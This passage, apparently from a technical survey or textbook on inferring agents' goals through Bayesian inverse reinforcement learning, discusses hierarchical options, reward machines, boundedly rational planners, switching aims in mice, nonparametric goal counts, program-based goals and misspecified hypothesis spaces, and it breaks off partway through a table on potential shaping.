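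The memory can belong to the environment, as with a locked door, or to the goal. If the agent wants to bring coffee to an office that is always open, the memory belongs to the goal, because the agent can enter without coffee but arriving counts only if it has some. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns against confusing the two. In its example, an agent can enter a room only after visiting another room that contains a key. An observer who overlooks the key sees the same move earn a reward only sometimes, and may wrongly attribute the memory to the goal. The remedy is to infer the environment's memory first and add it to each observation.

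### Planning in chunks

People often plan with ready-made routines, such as taking a taxi across town, and don't weigh every step. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this into Bayesian IRL. A routine of this kind, called an option, has its own policy, a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it stops. The agent chooses among options and single actions by the Boltzmann formula. The observer sees only the actions, so the probability of a record is a sum over all the ways of dividing it into options:

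$$P(D\mid R)\propto\sum_{o_1,\dots,o_n}\prod_k P(o_k\mid s_k,R)\,P(D_k\mid o_k)$$

Here o_k is the kth option in one possible division, s_k is the state where it starts, and D_k is the stretch of the record it has to produce.

Suppose an agent is three cells to the left of a door. In each cell it chooses the option "go to the door" with probability 0.4, a single step right with 0.3 and a single step left with 0.3. It could produce three steps right by choosing the option at once (0.4), after one single step (0.3 × 0.4), after two (0.3² × 0.4), or by never choosing it (0.3³), for a total probability of 0.583. If it instead chose left or right at random at each step, the probability would be 0.125. Options therefore make long straight walks much more probable than under the ordinary Boltzmann model, because an agent with an option for the whole walk can complete it with one choice.

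Cundy and Filan's first test used a simulated taxi driver in a 5-by-5 grid. Each move has a reward of −1, except moves into a few cells, which have a reward of 0, and the observer has to work out which cells those are. The driver knows some routes well, such as the way to a workplace next to one of the landmarks, and uses them even when they are slightly too long. Ordinary Bayesian IRL can explain these detours only by the driver's preferences, and it gave the true reward a lower and lower probability as the number of recorded trips rose. In a harder version, the observer didn't know the driver's routes and had only a prior over sets of up to three routes. After five trips, the hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the ordinary method.

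The second test used real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which a player starts on one Wikipedia page and tries to reach another by clicking links. The game assigns the target, so each player's goal was known. Cundy and Filan modelled players as having options for reaching the pages that appeared most often in the training data, and found that about 150 options fitted best. They then used the model to tell the player's real target from a random page equally far from the current page. Adding options raised accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This matched an older method based on how similar the pages' texts are, but a method with hand-made features did better.

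The method is Bayesian and uses no neural network. Cundy and Filan list every sequence of options that could have produced a record, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially. An algorithm can avoid this list by adding up the probabilities from one state to the next. Inferring which options a person has is harder. Cundy and Filan say their sampler would not work with 150 unknown options.

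Subgoal models also divide a record into stretches, each aimed at an intermediate target. Cundy and Filan contrast their approach with an earlier Bayesian subgoal model, in which the stages are part of the task. In their own approach, the planner imposes the stages as a shortcut, so the resulting plan can be worse than the best one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) presents a subgoal model that does not fix the number of subgoals beforehand.

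### Reward machines

A reward machine writes the memory into the goal. It has a small number of internal states, called nodes, and takes in a label for each place the agent visits. The current node and the label together determine the next node and the reward. This machine describes the task of fetching coffee and taking it to an office:

| Current node | Label "coffee" | Label "office" | No label |
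|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no coffee yet | go to node 2, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| 2: carrying coffee | stay, reward 0 | go to node 3, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| 3: delivered | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a reward machine supplies enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. If each state pairs the agent's position with the machine's current node, the task is a standard MDP.

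*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers such machines from behaviour alone. Each step of the record contains the agent's place, the labels it has seen so far and its action. For each candidate machine, the algorithm runs the labels through the machine to find the node at each step, solves the combined MDP for its Q-values and computes the Boltzmann likelihood as usual. The prior favours simple machines, in which most labels leave the node unchanged and give no reward.

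Even the coffee table, with three nodes, three labels and two possible rewards, is one of about ten million machines of its size. It is also unclear what the average of two machines would mean. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine, using simulated annealing. This is a random walk that accepts almost any change at first and becomes more selective as a "temperature" T falls. It accepts a new machine R₂ in place of R₁ with probability

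$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(D\mid R_2)}{P(D\mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right)$$

The temperature T applies to the likelihood but not to the prior. The final choice among machines uses the lowest temperature reached, which was between 50 and 300. At a temperature of 200, 25,000 recorded steps carry as much weight against the prior as 125 steps normally would. The result is the best machine found under a deliberately weakened likelihood, with no measure of how uncertain it is.

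Topper and colleagues tested the method in three grids and trained a learner on each inferred machine. In a task about reaching a charger without being wet, the learner and the expert both earned 1.0 per episode. In the coffee task, the learner earned 0.68 and the expert 0.55. With a choice of weak or strong coffee, the learner earned 2.0 and the expert 1.37. The learner could do better because the researchers made the expert act noisily. But the method needed between 100 and 1,000 episodes, and the researchers supplied the number of nodes and the possible rewards. They tested the learners in the same grids, where a wrong machine can still lead to good behaviour.

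Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, worked out which reward machines can be told apart from an agent's behaviour. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. Their method collects such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine consistent with all of them. When the task was to patrol four rooms in order, only the true machine and versions of it with the nodes renamed remained.

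A block-stacking task went less well. The robot had to build one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 and then nothing more. After either outcome, nothing the robot did could change its reward, so it acted at random, and its behaviour looked exactly the same after success as after failure. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted this behaviour, and in the smallest, success and failure led to the same final node.

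An observer who can ask questions can shrink a long list of candidates much faster. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) look for pairs of histories that half the candidates place in the same node and half place in different nodes. They then check how the agent would act after each history. If it acts differently, they can rule out the half that placed both histories in the same node. In a warehouse task, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the agent's behaviour after histories of up to three steps. In all 15 trials, questions chosen this way left only the true machine, apart from renamings, by the time the histories were 12 steps long. Random questions had ruled out almost nothing at 20 steps. Both methods use logic and are neither Bayesian nor neural. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities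 after any history it asks about, but a finite recording gives only approximate ones.

### Following a plan as it unfolds

A reward machine describes what the agent wants at each stage but still assumes that it plans the whole task well. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only part of the way. The agent searches for a route to its goal until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again. With the paper's usual settings, the budget averages about 38 search steps. The agent's mistakes come from stopping the search too early and from randomness in the search, whereas in the Boltzmann model they come from slips in single actions.

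The observer runs this model in reverse using a set of particles, each of which is a hypothesis made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out, and reweights each particle according to how well its plan predicted the observation. It can also drop unlikely particles and copy likely ones. The weights of the particles with a given goal add up to that goal's approximate posterior probability. The method is Bayesian but uses no neural network.

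One of the test environments is a maze with three gems, locked doors, and keys that each work once. In one recording, the agent picks up a key, sets off, realises that it needs another and turns back. After the turn, the particle method switches to the right gem, but Bayesian IRL continues to favour the wrong one because the Boltzmann model treats turning back as a plausible slip. In another recording, the agent spends its first key on the nearest door and can then never reach the gem it wants, but the particle method still identifies that gem. Eight people judged ten recordings from this maze, six of them inefficient or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the particle method's and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL's.

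Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy in four environments. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the recording. "Bayesian IRL with a preview" was given all the recordings in advance so that its planner could focus on the states in them.

| Environment (number of goals) | Particles, early / late | Bayesian IRL, early / late | Bayesian IRL with a preview, early / late |
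|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53 / 67 | 33 / 92 | 42 / 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74 / 74 | 33 / 33 | 44 / 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 78 / 91 | 42 / 56 | 73 / 96 |
| Attacks on servers (20) | 65 / 87 | 5 / 5 | 94 / 100 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance with the gems and the servers because its planner failed to finish, so those results are weak evidence about the Boltzmann model. The version with a preview was more accurate than the particle method late in every recording. The particle method's main advantages are early accuracy and speed. In the maze, it took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary Bayesian IRL. The inefficient recordings in this comparison were also generated by the same planning model that the particle method assumes, although the method reached 79 per cent accuracy in the maze and 73 per cent with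 the blocks on recordings of five people.

In this framework, getting a key is only a step in a plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every goal on their list as final, with none serving another, and that the list has to be finite.

### Aims that drift or switch

The methods so far assume one goal for the whole record. An animal's aims can also change as it gets tired or has had enough to drink. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, wrote the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps:

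$$r_t(s)=\sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each map u_k gives a reward for every place, and its weight α_{k,t} drifts over time. A Gaussian random-walk prior makes large jumps in the weights improbable. The method finds the most probable maps and weights but does not return a posterior over rewards, and it does not use a neural network.

Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to mice that moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. From 200 trips by thirsty mice, they found two maps, one with a high reward at the water port and the other with a high reward at the entrance, the mice's way home. Water was worth more at first, but home was worth more after about six seconds. For mice that were not thirsty and had no water port, they found a map that rewarded exploring instead of the water map.

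The weights are shared across all trips, so a gradual change in them doesn't show that any one mouse changed its aim gradually. If half the mice switched suddenly after five seconds and half after seven, the shared weights could still change smoothly.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent switches suddenly between a fixed number of aims, each with its own reward. The chance of switching depends only on the current aim. The algorithm, expectation-maximisation, estimates how probable each aim is at every step, refits each aim's reward to the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats. It gives probabilities for the aims but only one estimate of each reward.

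The method predicted the labyrinth mice better than dynamic IRL did, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that switches describe natural behaviour better than drift. But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference. In their simulated grid, the method did better even when both methods had only one aim, so part of its advantage comes from how it fits rewards. They also applied it to mice choosing between two water spouts and found three "intentions", which they called exploitation, exploration and disengagement. The mice presumably wanted water under all three, so these look more like strategies than goals. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same approach to people deciding repeatedly how much to contribute to a shared pot.

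If switching depends only on the current aim, the model can't represent frustration that builds up over time. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps and gives every aim a weight at each step. PRISM is the only one of these methods with a neural network, but it still learns each reward as a table and returns a single estimate.

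The first test of PRISM used a simulated agent that became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. For the reward behind giving up, PRISM's average error in value was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the method of Zhu and colleagues. For the reward behind reaching the goal, PRISM's error was 2.40 and theirs was 2.51, but a method with only one reward did better than both, at 2.06. On the mouse labyrinth, PRISM predicted held-out data better than SWIRL, a method whose memory covers a fixed number of past steps, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. The three aims in its model were water, home and exploration.

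The problem with these likelihoods is that the network's input at each step includes the action the model is supposed to explain. Suppose one aim predicts "left" with probability 0.9, another predicts "right" with probability 0.9, and a mouse turns left or right at random. A forecast made before each turn can't give the turns an average probability above 0.5, but a network that receives the turn as input can put all its weight on the matching aim and score 0.9 every time. If the held-out scores use these weights, they overstate how well PRISM predicts behaviour, and adding more aims will tend to raise them further.

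Sheng and colleagues also used PRISM on recordings of people steering a robot arm. With four aims, it divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. They take this as a sign that goal switching occurs in artificial agents as well as biological ones. But people controlled the arm, and one would also expect approaching, grasping and carrying from someone whose only goal was to move the object.

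### One distant goal or several near ones?

This ambiguity can be complete, as in the corridor with the key. Suppose one agent's only goal is to open the door, which is worth 1.88. Another agent wants the key for its own sake, which is worth 1, and starts to want the door, also worth 1.88, only once it has the key. The discount factor is 0.9. For the first agent, getting the key is worth 1.88 × 0.9⁶ = 1, because the door is six moves further on. The two agents therefore have the same Q-values in every cell, with and without the key. They take each action with the same probability, so we cannot distinguish them by their behaviour in this corridor, however long we watch.

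The same construction works for any task in which the agent has to complete one stage before the next. As with MacGlashan and Littman's short-horizon learners, rewards that copy the value of what comes later can replace the distant goal. An observer can use the prior to favour one of the two explanations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that letting the reward change over time adds ambiguity at every step, and proposes favouring explanations with few changes. That would favour the single goal here, but on the basis of an assumption about agents rather than evidence from this one.

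Changing the corridor can provide evidence. The table shows each agent's probability of making one choice after each of four changes, if β = 5 and the agent knows about the change.

| Change | Choice to watch | One goal: the door | Wants the key, then the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves the door unlocked | Step right from cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Someone bricks up the door | Step left from cell 4 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
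| There are two keys: one is 3 moves away and then 9 from the door, the other 4 moves away and then 3 from the door | Go for the key near the door | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Someone hands the agent the key in cell 4 | Step right from cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Unlocking the door is a strong test. If the agent then takes three steps right, straight to the door, the odds favour the single goal by about 16 to 1. The observer learns nothing from handing over the key, because both agents then want the door. The 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues could not distinguish these two agents either, because its questions vary the agent's history but not the environment, and in the original corridor the agents behave identically after every history.

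If the agent walks to the key when the door is open, that still does not prove that it wants the key. It may have stopped planning too soon to notice the open door, like the agents of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, or it may be following a familiar routine, like Cundy and Filan's taxi driver. Showing it the open door before the next trial would address the first possibility. Moving the key would help test the second, because an agent following a fixed routine would go to the key's old location.

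The test with two keys can sometimes work without an experiment, because it depends on whether early choices prepare for later ones. The models of drifting and switching aims compute Q-values at each moment as if the current aim would last forever, so they predict no such preparation unless the reward for the earlier stage includes it. In the robot recordings, an observer could check whether people grasp the same object differently depending on where they are about to put it.

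The water port gave the mice water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that leaves after drinking may have stopped wanting water, or it may be just as thirsty and know that the port is empty. If the state included the time since the last drink, one unchanging reward might explain both the arrival and the departure. Refilling the port at once, with a signal the mouse has learned, would help to separate the two explanations, because a mouse that was still thirsty should turn back.

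## What if the agent's motives cannot be listed in advance?

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the rewards that the observer has allowed for. A reward with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the agent does. The probabilities of the other rewards always sum to 1, even if all of those rewards are wrong.

The corridor shows how badly inference can fail when the observer's list omits what the agent wants. The observer again lists two goals, the left end and the right end, and considers them equally likely, with γ = 0.9 and β = 5. This time the agent wants neither. It likes cells 5 and 6, perhaps because they are warm, and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in one of them. From cell 4 it steps right, then paces between cells 5 and 6.

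Each round trip from cell 5 to cell 6 and back has a probability of 0.702 × 0.279 ≈ 0.196 under the right-hand goal and 0.333 × 0.651 ≈ 0.217 under the left-hand goal. Both goals explain the behaviour poorly, but each round trip multiplies the odds in favour of the left-hand goal by about 1.11.

| Round trips seen | Posterior for the right end | Posterior for the left end | Posterior for the true reward, had its prior been one in a million |
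|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.79 | above 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

After 50 round trips the observer is 99 per cent sure that the agent wants to reach the left end, although the agent has never gone left of cell 4. The extra data only made the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The last column shows the same calculation with the true reward on the list at a prior of one in a million, and ten round trips are then enough to find it. Leaving the true reward off the list gives it a prior of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

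Nobody can list every possible motive, although a complete list would be safest, and each entry would need its own planning. Some researchers have instead left the number of goals open, and others generate candidate goals while observing the agent.

### An open number of goals

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim start with recordings of several agents, without knowing how many different rewards the agents have or which recordings share one. They assume only that the reward stays fixed within each recording.

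Their prior is a Dirichlet process, which statisticians usually explain as a Chinese restaurant with endlessly many tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or opens a new table with probability proportional to a constant α, the concentration. Here the customers are recordings and the tables are goals. If M recordings have come in and n_k of them have goal k, the probabilities for the next one are

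$$P(\text{goal } k)=\frac{n_k}{M+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new goal})=\frac{\alpha}{M+\alpha}$$

Suppose α is 1 and the observer has seen ten recordings, seven with one goal and three with another. Before the observer sees the next recording, the chance that it has the first goal is 7 in 11, the second 3 in 11, and a new one 1 in 11. The behaviour in the recording then changes these odds. Suppose it has probability 0.001 under the first goal, 0.002 under the second and 0.05 under a new reward drawn from the prior. Multiplying by 7, 3 and 1 gives weights of 0.007, 0.006 and 0.05, so the chance of a new goal rises to 79 per cent. The prior chance of a new goal shrinks as recordings accumulate but never reaches zero. With α = 1, the expected number of goals is about three in ten recordings and five in a hundred.

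Choi and Kim's sampler alternates between proposing a new goal for each recording, creating a reward if that goal is not already in use, and adjusting each group's reward, guided by the gradient of the posterior. They tested it on a simulated motorway with three driving styles, one of which was deliberately hitting other cars. From three recordings per driver, it found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average, and its policies lost 0.35 in value. Treating every recording separately lost 0.52. An older clustering method, which needs a maximum number of groups, lost 0.89 with a maximum of six and 4.53 with the correct maximum of three, because it often got stuck in a poor solution.

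Four players with different styles each recorded three games of the video game Mario Bros, and the method found five groups among the twelve games. It put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's games, and it put one of the enemy killer's games in a separate group. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's game as an error.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, rebuilt the method and ran it on a 10-by-10 version of Objectworld. They scored the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random grouping and 1 for perfect grouping. With two kinds of agent and 20 recordings, the sampler found two groups and scored 1.000 after 500 passes through the data. The data had to outweigh the prior to produce this result, because α was 5, and the prior alone would give eight or nine goals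 on average for 20 recordings. A run with the same settings that stopped after 300 passes found three groups and scored 0.458.

Sorting the recordings correctly is also easier than finding out what the agents want. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and inferred feature weights to length 1 and measured the distance between them. Two unrelated sets of weights, at right angles to each other, would be 1.41 apart. The sampler's error was 1.355, compared with 1.194 for a baseline that fitted one reward to all the agents. These errors suggest that the inferred weights barely resembled the true ones, although Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the rewards as accurately recovered.

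With three kinds of agent, the score fell to 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another. The first grid had no blue objects, so an agent that liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red. The second grid had all the colours, but the agents' paths overlapped so much that the sampler kept merging two of the groups. Splitting the work among eight processors made the program 4.79 times as fast as on one, but the score on the two-agent problem dropped from 0.800 to 0.140, because the program treated two copies of a goal as different if their weights differed by more than a millionth.

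Even with an unlimited number of goals, the range of goals is limited, because every reward in these experiments is a weighted sum of features that somebody chose. A Mario player's goal of finding hidden rooms has a prior probability of zero unless hidden rooms are a feature. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* partly addresses this with an algorithm that builds new features by joining given ones with a logical "and". It could construct "near red and near blue", the combination missing from the earlier example, but not a feature for an object that the designer had never mentioned. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the observations into groups and explains each group with a simple reward. Here too, the form of the rewards is fixed in advance, although their number is not.

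### Proposing goals while watching

People guess each other's goals without running through a list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied how they might do this, using a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. With 9 to 11 blocks, between 145 and 807 English words are possible.

Their algorithm extends the particle method for inverse planning. At each step, a simple model of letter sequences looks at the letters stacked so far and proposes words that would complete them. A planner then works out how sensible the agent's moves would have been if each word were the goal. Suppose the stack reads "ink". The word "pink" comes up as a proposal, but if the agent then puts a T on top of the loose P, anyone spelling "pink" would have to take it off again, so "pink" loses most of its weight. The weight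 of each proposal is

$$w=\frac{P(g)\,P(\text{actions}\mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

where Q(g) is the probability that the letter model proposes word g. Dividing by Q corrects for the letter model's habits. If it proposes one word ten times as often as another that is equally good, each copy of the first gets a tenth of the weight. The correction works on average over many samples, but a run that tracks only two words at a time can still be led astray by an early coincidence.

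People can be misled too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 100 people play eight of 16 rounds each, then compared the distribution of their guesses with each model's. On a measure of overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), the combined method scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact Bayesian inference over all the words scored 0.31, and the letter model without the planner scored 0.30 to 0.32. The version of the combined method that kept only two samples matched people best. In one round with misleading early moves, both that version and the human players kept favouring "atom" and "custom" after the evidence went against those words.

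The gaps are small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the proposal method on the same human guesses. However, two halves of the human group overlapped by only 0.44, so there wasn't much room for a better score. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can do without a complete search, but weaker evidence about unlisted motives, because every candidate still came from a dictionary. The goal of sorting the blocks by colour, for example, would have had a prior of zero.

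### Goals written as programs

A programming language can express many more goals than a dictionary. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a goal as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns a task for a robot's planner, with ordered subgoals and conditions to maintain along the way. One such program, "Put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size", works for any set of utensils.

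A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, generates a pool of candidate programs from one to three demonstrations. The planner scores each program by how reasonable the demonstration would be if that program were the goal. It compares the demonstrated plan with other plans that would have achieved the same thing, so a detour counts as evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct route was available. The scoring also favours specific goals. If one in twenty of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keeps the mug upright throughout, a demonstration with an upright mug is about twenty times as probable under a goal that requires this as under one that doesn't. The vision-language model then uses the scores to write better programs, and the cycle repeats.

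Zandonati and colleagues compared this with the same language model without the planner's scores. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in new scenes.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, spatial | 1 | 30.4 | 18.7 |
| Simulated, spatial | 3 | 58.9 | 22.4 |
| Simulated, with counting and conditions | 3 | 24.0 | 14.5 |
| Real robot arm | 3 | 57 | 10 |

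The language model improved little with two extra demonstrations when no planner checked its proposals. On the robot, the full method found a program equivalent to the demonstrator's intention in three of the four tasks, while the version without scores found none. The robot test covered only four tasks, and the success rates measure planned behaviour and exclude dropped objects.

As in the corridor example, the weights add up to 1 whether or not the right answer is among the candidates, because Zandonati and colleagues normalise the scores over the pool of programs. They also don't correct for how likely the language model was to write each program, as the block-stacking method does for words, and they keep only the best program at the end. The weights are useful for ranking programs, but they don't give the probability that the robot has understood. The planner can only pick up, move and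 place things, so the method can't handle a demonstrator who wants to polish the mug.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the reward function as code. The model repeatedly rewrites the code to give high rewards to states from the expert's recordings and low rewards to states from other behaviour. The method keeps the programs that best separate the two, so it gives one answer and no posterior. With eight expert demonstrations per task, it perfectly separated held-out expert states from other states in all 20 tasks of BabyAI, a set of simulated mazes. An agent trained on a single reward program for many tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

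Perfect separation did not always produce a usable reward. In a task about opening a matching door, the inferred program led to 35 per cent success, compared with 79 per cent for the true reward. The method also did worse than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasons poorly about such lists, and say that neural networks are better suited to them.

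### Adding goals during a conversation

If the agent can talk, its words are also evidence of its goals. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a short list of possible goals in plain English, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". To test how well each goal explains a remark, the method tells a language model to role-play a person with that goal and measures the probability the model gives to the user's actual words. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

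The list always includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person with no stated aim. If the user asks for something refreshing, neither cocoa nor noodles explains the request well, so the unspecified goal ranks highest. The program then uses a language model to suggest new goals. It also removes goals that have become irrelevant or have stayed at the bottom of the ranking for several rounds. Including the unspecified goal reduced accuracy only slightly. In a multiple-choice test with 20 listed goals, the accuracy of the smaller of two models fell from 94.4 to 93.2 per cent.

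The full system's results are mixed. A language model played the users, and human raters judged how well the final shopping basket or the robot's actions suited them. The raters scored the system above a version that kept a list of goals without probabilities. Their scores for the system did not differ significantly from those for a version that kept no goals and acted directly on the transcript. So the probabilities help once there is a list, but Ma and colleagues haven't shown that an assistant needs the list to serve its user well. A list is still useful to anyone who wants to inspect what the assistant believes.

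### What a neural reward adds

A neural network can learn a reward function without a list of possible motives. In the corridor, a network that takes in the cell number can learn high rewards for cells 5 and 6 even if nobody has thought of warmth as a motive. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural reward function without fixing the number of goals in advance. One large network turns the state into a set of features that all the goals share, and each goal has its own small layer on top. The method uses a Chinese restaurant process to determine whether a recording needs a new layer.

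In multi-goal versions of Objectworld and Binaryworld, this gave better policies than Choi and Kim's method, which was restricted to weighted sums. It also outperformed versions that fixed the number of goals at two or five when that number was wrong. The number of goals it found still depended on α. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, lower values produced too few goals, and higher values produced too many. Bighashdel and colleagues judged full Bayesian inference infeasible with deep networks, so they kept probabilities for the grouping but only one estimate of each reward.

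The designer's choices still limit what such a network can learn. If its only input is the distance to the nearer end of the corridor, cells 5 and 3 have the same input, as do cells 6 and 2. The network must then give the agent's favourite cells the same reward as their mirror images. The true reward again has a prior of zero, this time because of the choice of input rather than an incomplete list.

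Other rewards are possible but so improbable that they are nearly ruled out. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a reward of 10 has about 2 × 10⁻²² times the density of a reward of 0. The structure of the model can have a similar effect, as the Gaussian process's kernel did on Binaryworld.

We also can't read the motive from a network, even one that fits perfectly. The same high rewards in cells 5 and 6 could reflect warmth, light or distance from a noisy door. Someone has to think of these possibilities and then change the heating or the lighting to see whether the agent moves. A reward written as code is easier to read, but the names in it are a language model's guesses and need the same test.

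### Noticing that no goal fits

The observer can't tell from the posterior alone that every candidate is wrong, because the posterior only compares the candidates with each other. The observer also has to check how well the best candidate predicts the behaviour. In the corridor, an aimless walker would make each round trip with probability 0.25, which is higher than the probability under either listed goal. After 50 round trips, the record is about 1,800 times as probable under aimless walking as under the left-hand goal. If the observer had included aimless walking as a third hypothesis with a prior of 10 per cent, its posterior would now be above 99 per cent. Ma and colleagues' unspecified goal works on the same principle.

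In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) get a similar warning by having their robot infer β together with the goal. A goal that explains the person's behaviour well gets a high β. If no goal does, the robot can account for the behaviour only by supposing that the person acts almost at random, so β is low for every goal. In the corridor, the best-fitting β after 50 round trips is exactly 0 for both ends.

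In their example, a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup to a table. The robot's model includes three concerns: efficiency, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. When a real person demonstrated staying close to the table, the robot identified the right concern with a fairly high β, despite the person's shaky movements. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the three concerns, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the goals at the lowest values of β. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input. At β = 0 it ignores the input automatically, because every goal predicts the behaviour equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. β can be compared between goals only if each goal's reward weights have the same overall size, since doubling the weights and halving β predicts the same behaviour.

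A low β can also arise when the agent has a listed goal but is careless. The two cases can be separated by checking whether the behaviour is predictable without assuming any goal. The agent in the corridor goes right from cell 5 and left from cell 6 every time, so a behavioural clone would soon predict it almost perfectly, whereas a careless agent would be less regular. When a clone clearly predicts behaviour better than every reward model, the models are missing something, though not necessarily a goal. In the road-crossing and overtaking games of Kim and colleagues, cloning also predicted players best, possibly because of how the reward models represented planning.

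These checks become less sensitive as the set of candidate rewards grows. Bobu and colleagues point out that a flexible model can often find some reward that nearly explains the input and treat the rest as noise. They expect the mistake to show only with much more, and more varied, input, because each piece may fit some goal even when no single goal fits them all. Even a short list can hide an error. An agent on its way to another room beyond cell 7 would walk to the right-hand end exactly as the listed goal predicts, so β would be high and the observer would get no warning. The observer would discover the error only by continuing to watch after the agent reached cell 7.

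## Which errors remain however much behaviour is observed?

A longer recording would reveal the mistake about the room beyond cell 7, but other errors remain however much behaviour is observed. Two different rewards may predict exactly the same behaviour, in which case no recording can distinguish them and the true reward is not identifiable. The observer's model may also be misspecified, meaning that it includes a false assumption about how the agent's reward leads to its actions. More recordings can then make the observer more confident in a wrong answer.

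### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

The earlier argument about wrong discount factors changed the reward without affecting behaviour, using a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state. When an action can lead to several states, the changed version of a reward R is:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This change is known as potential shaping, and programmers often use it deliberately to help a learning program along. To find its effect on the Q-values, guess that every Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s), and put that guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

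$$R'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\big[Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big]=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The potential of the next state appears in the new reward and, with the opposite sign, in the next Q-values, so it cancels. The guess therefore satisfies the equation and is its only solution. The Q-values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, which leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. Every possible recording is then equally likely under R and R′, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however much behaviour is observed.

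In the corridor, the goal is on the right and each cell's potential is the value of its best action. The potential is 0 after the agent reaches the goal.

| Cell | Potential | Value of stepping right / left with the goal | New reward for stepping right / left | Probability of stepping right under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
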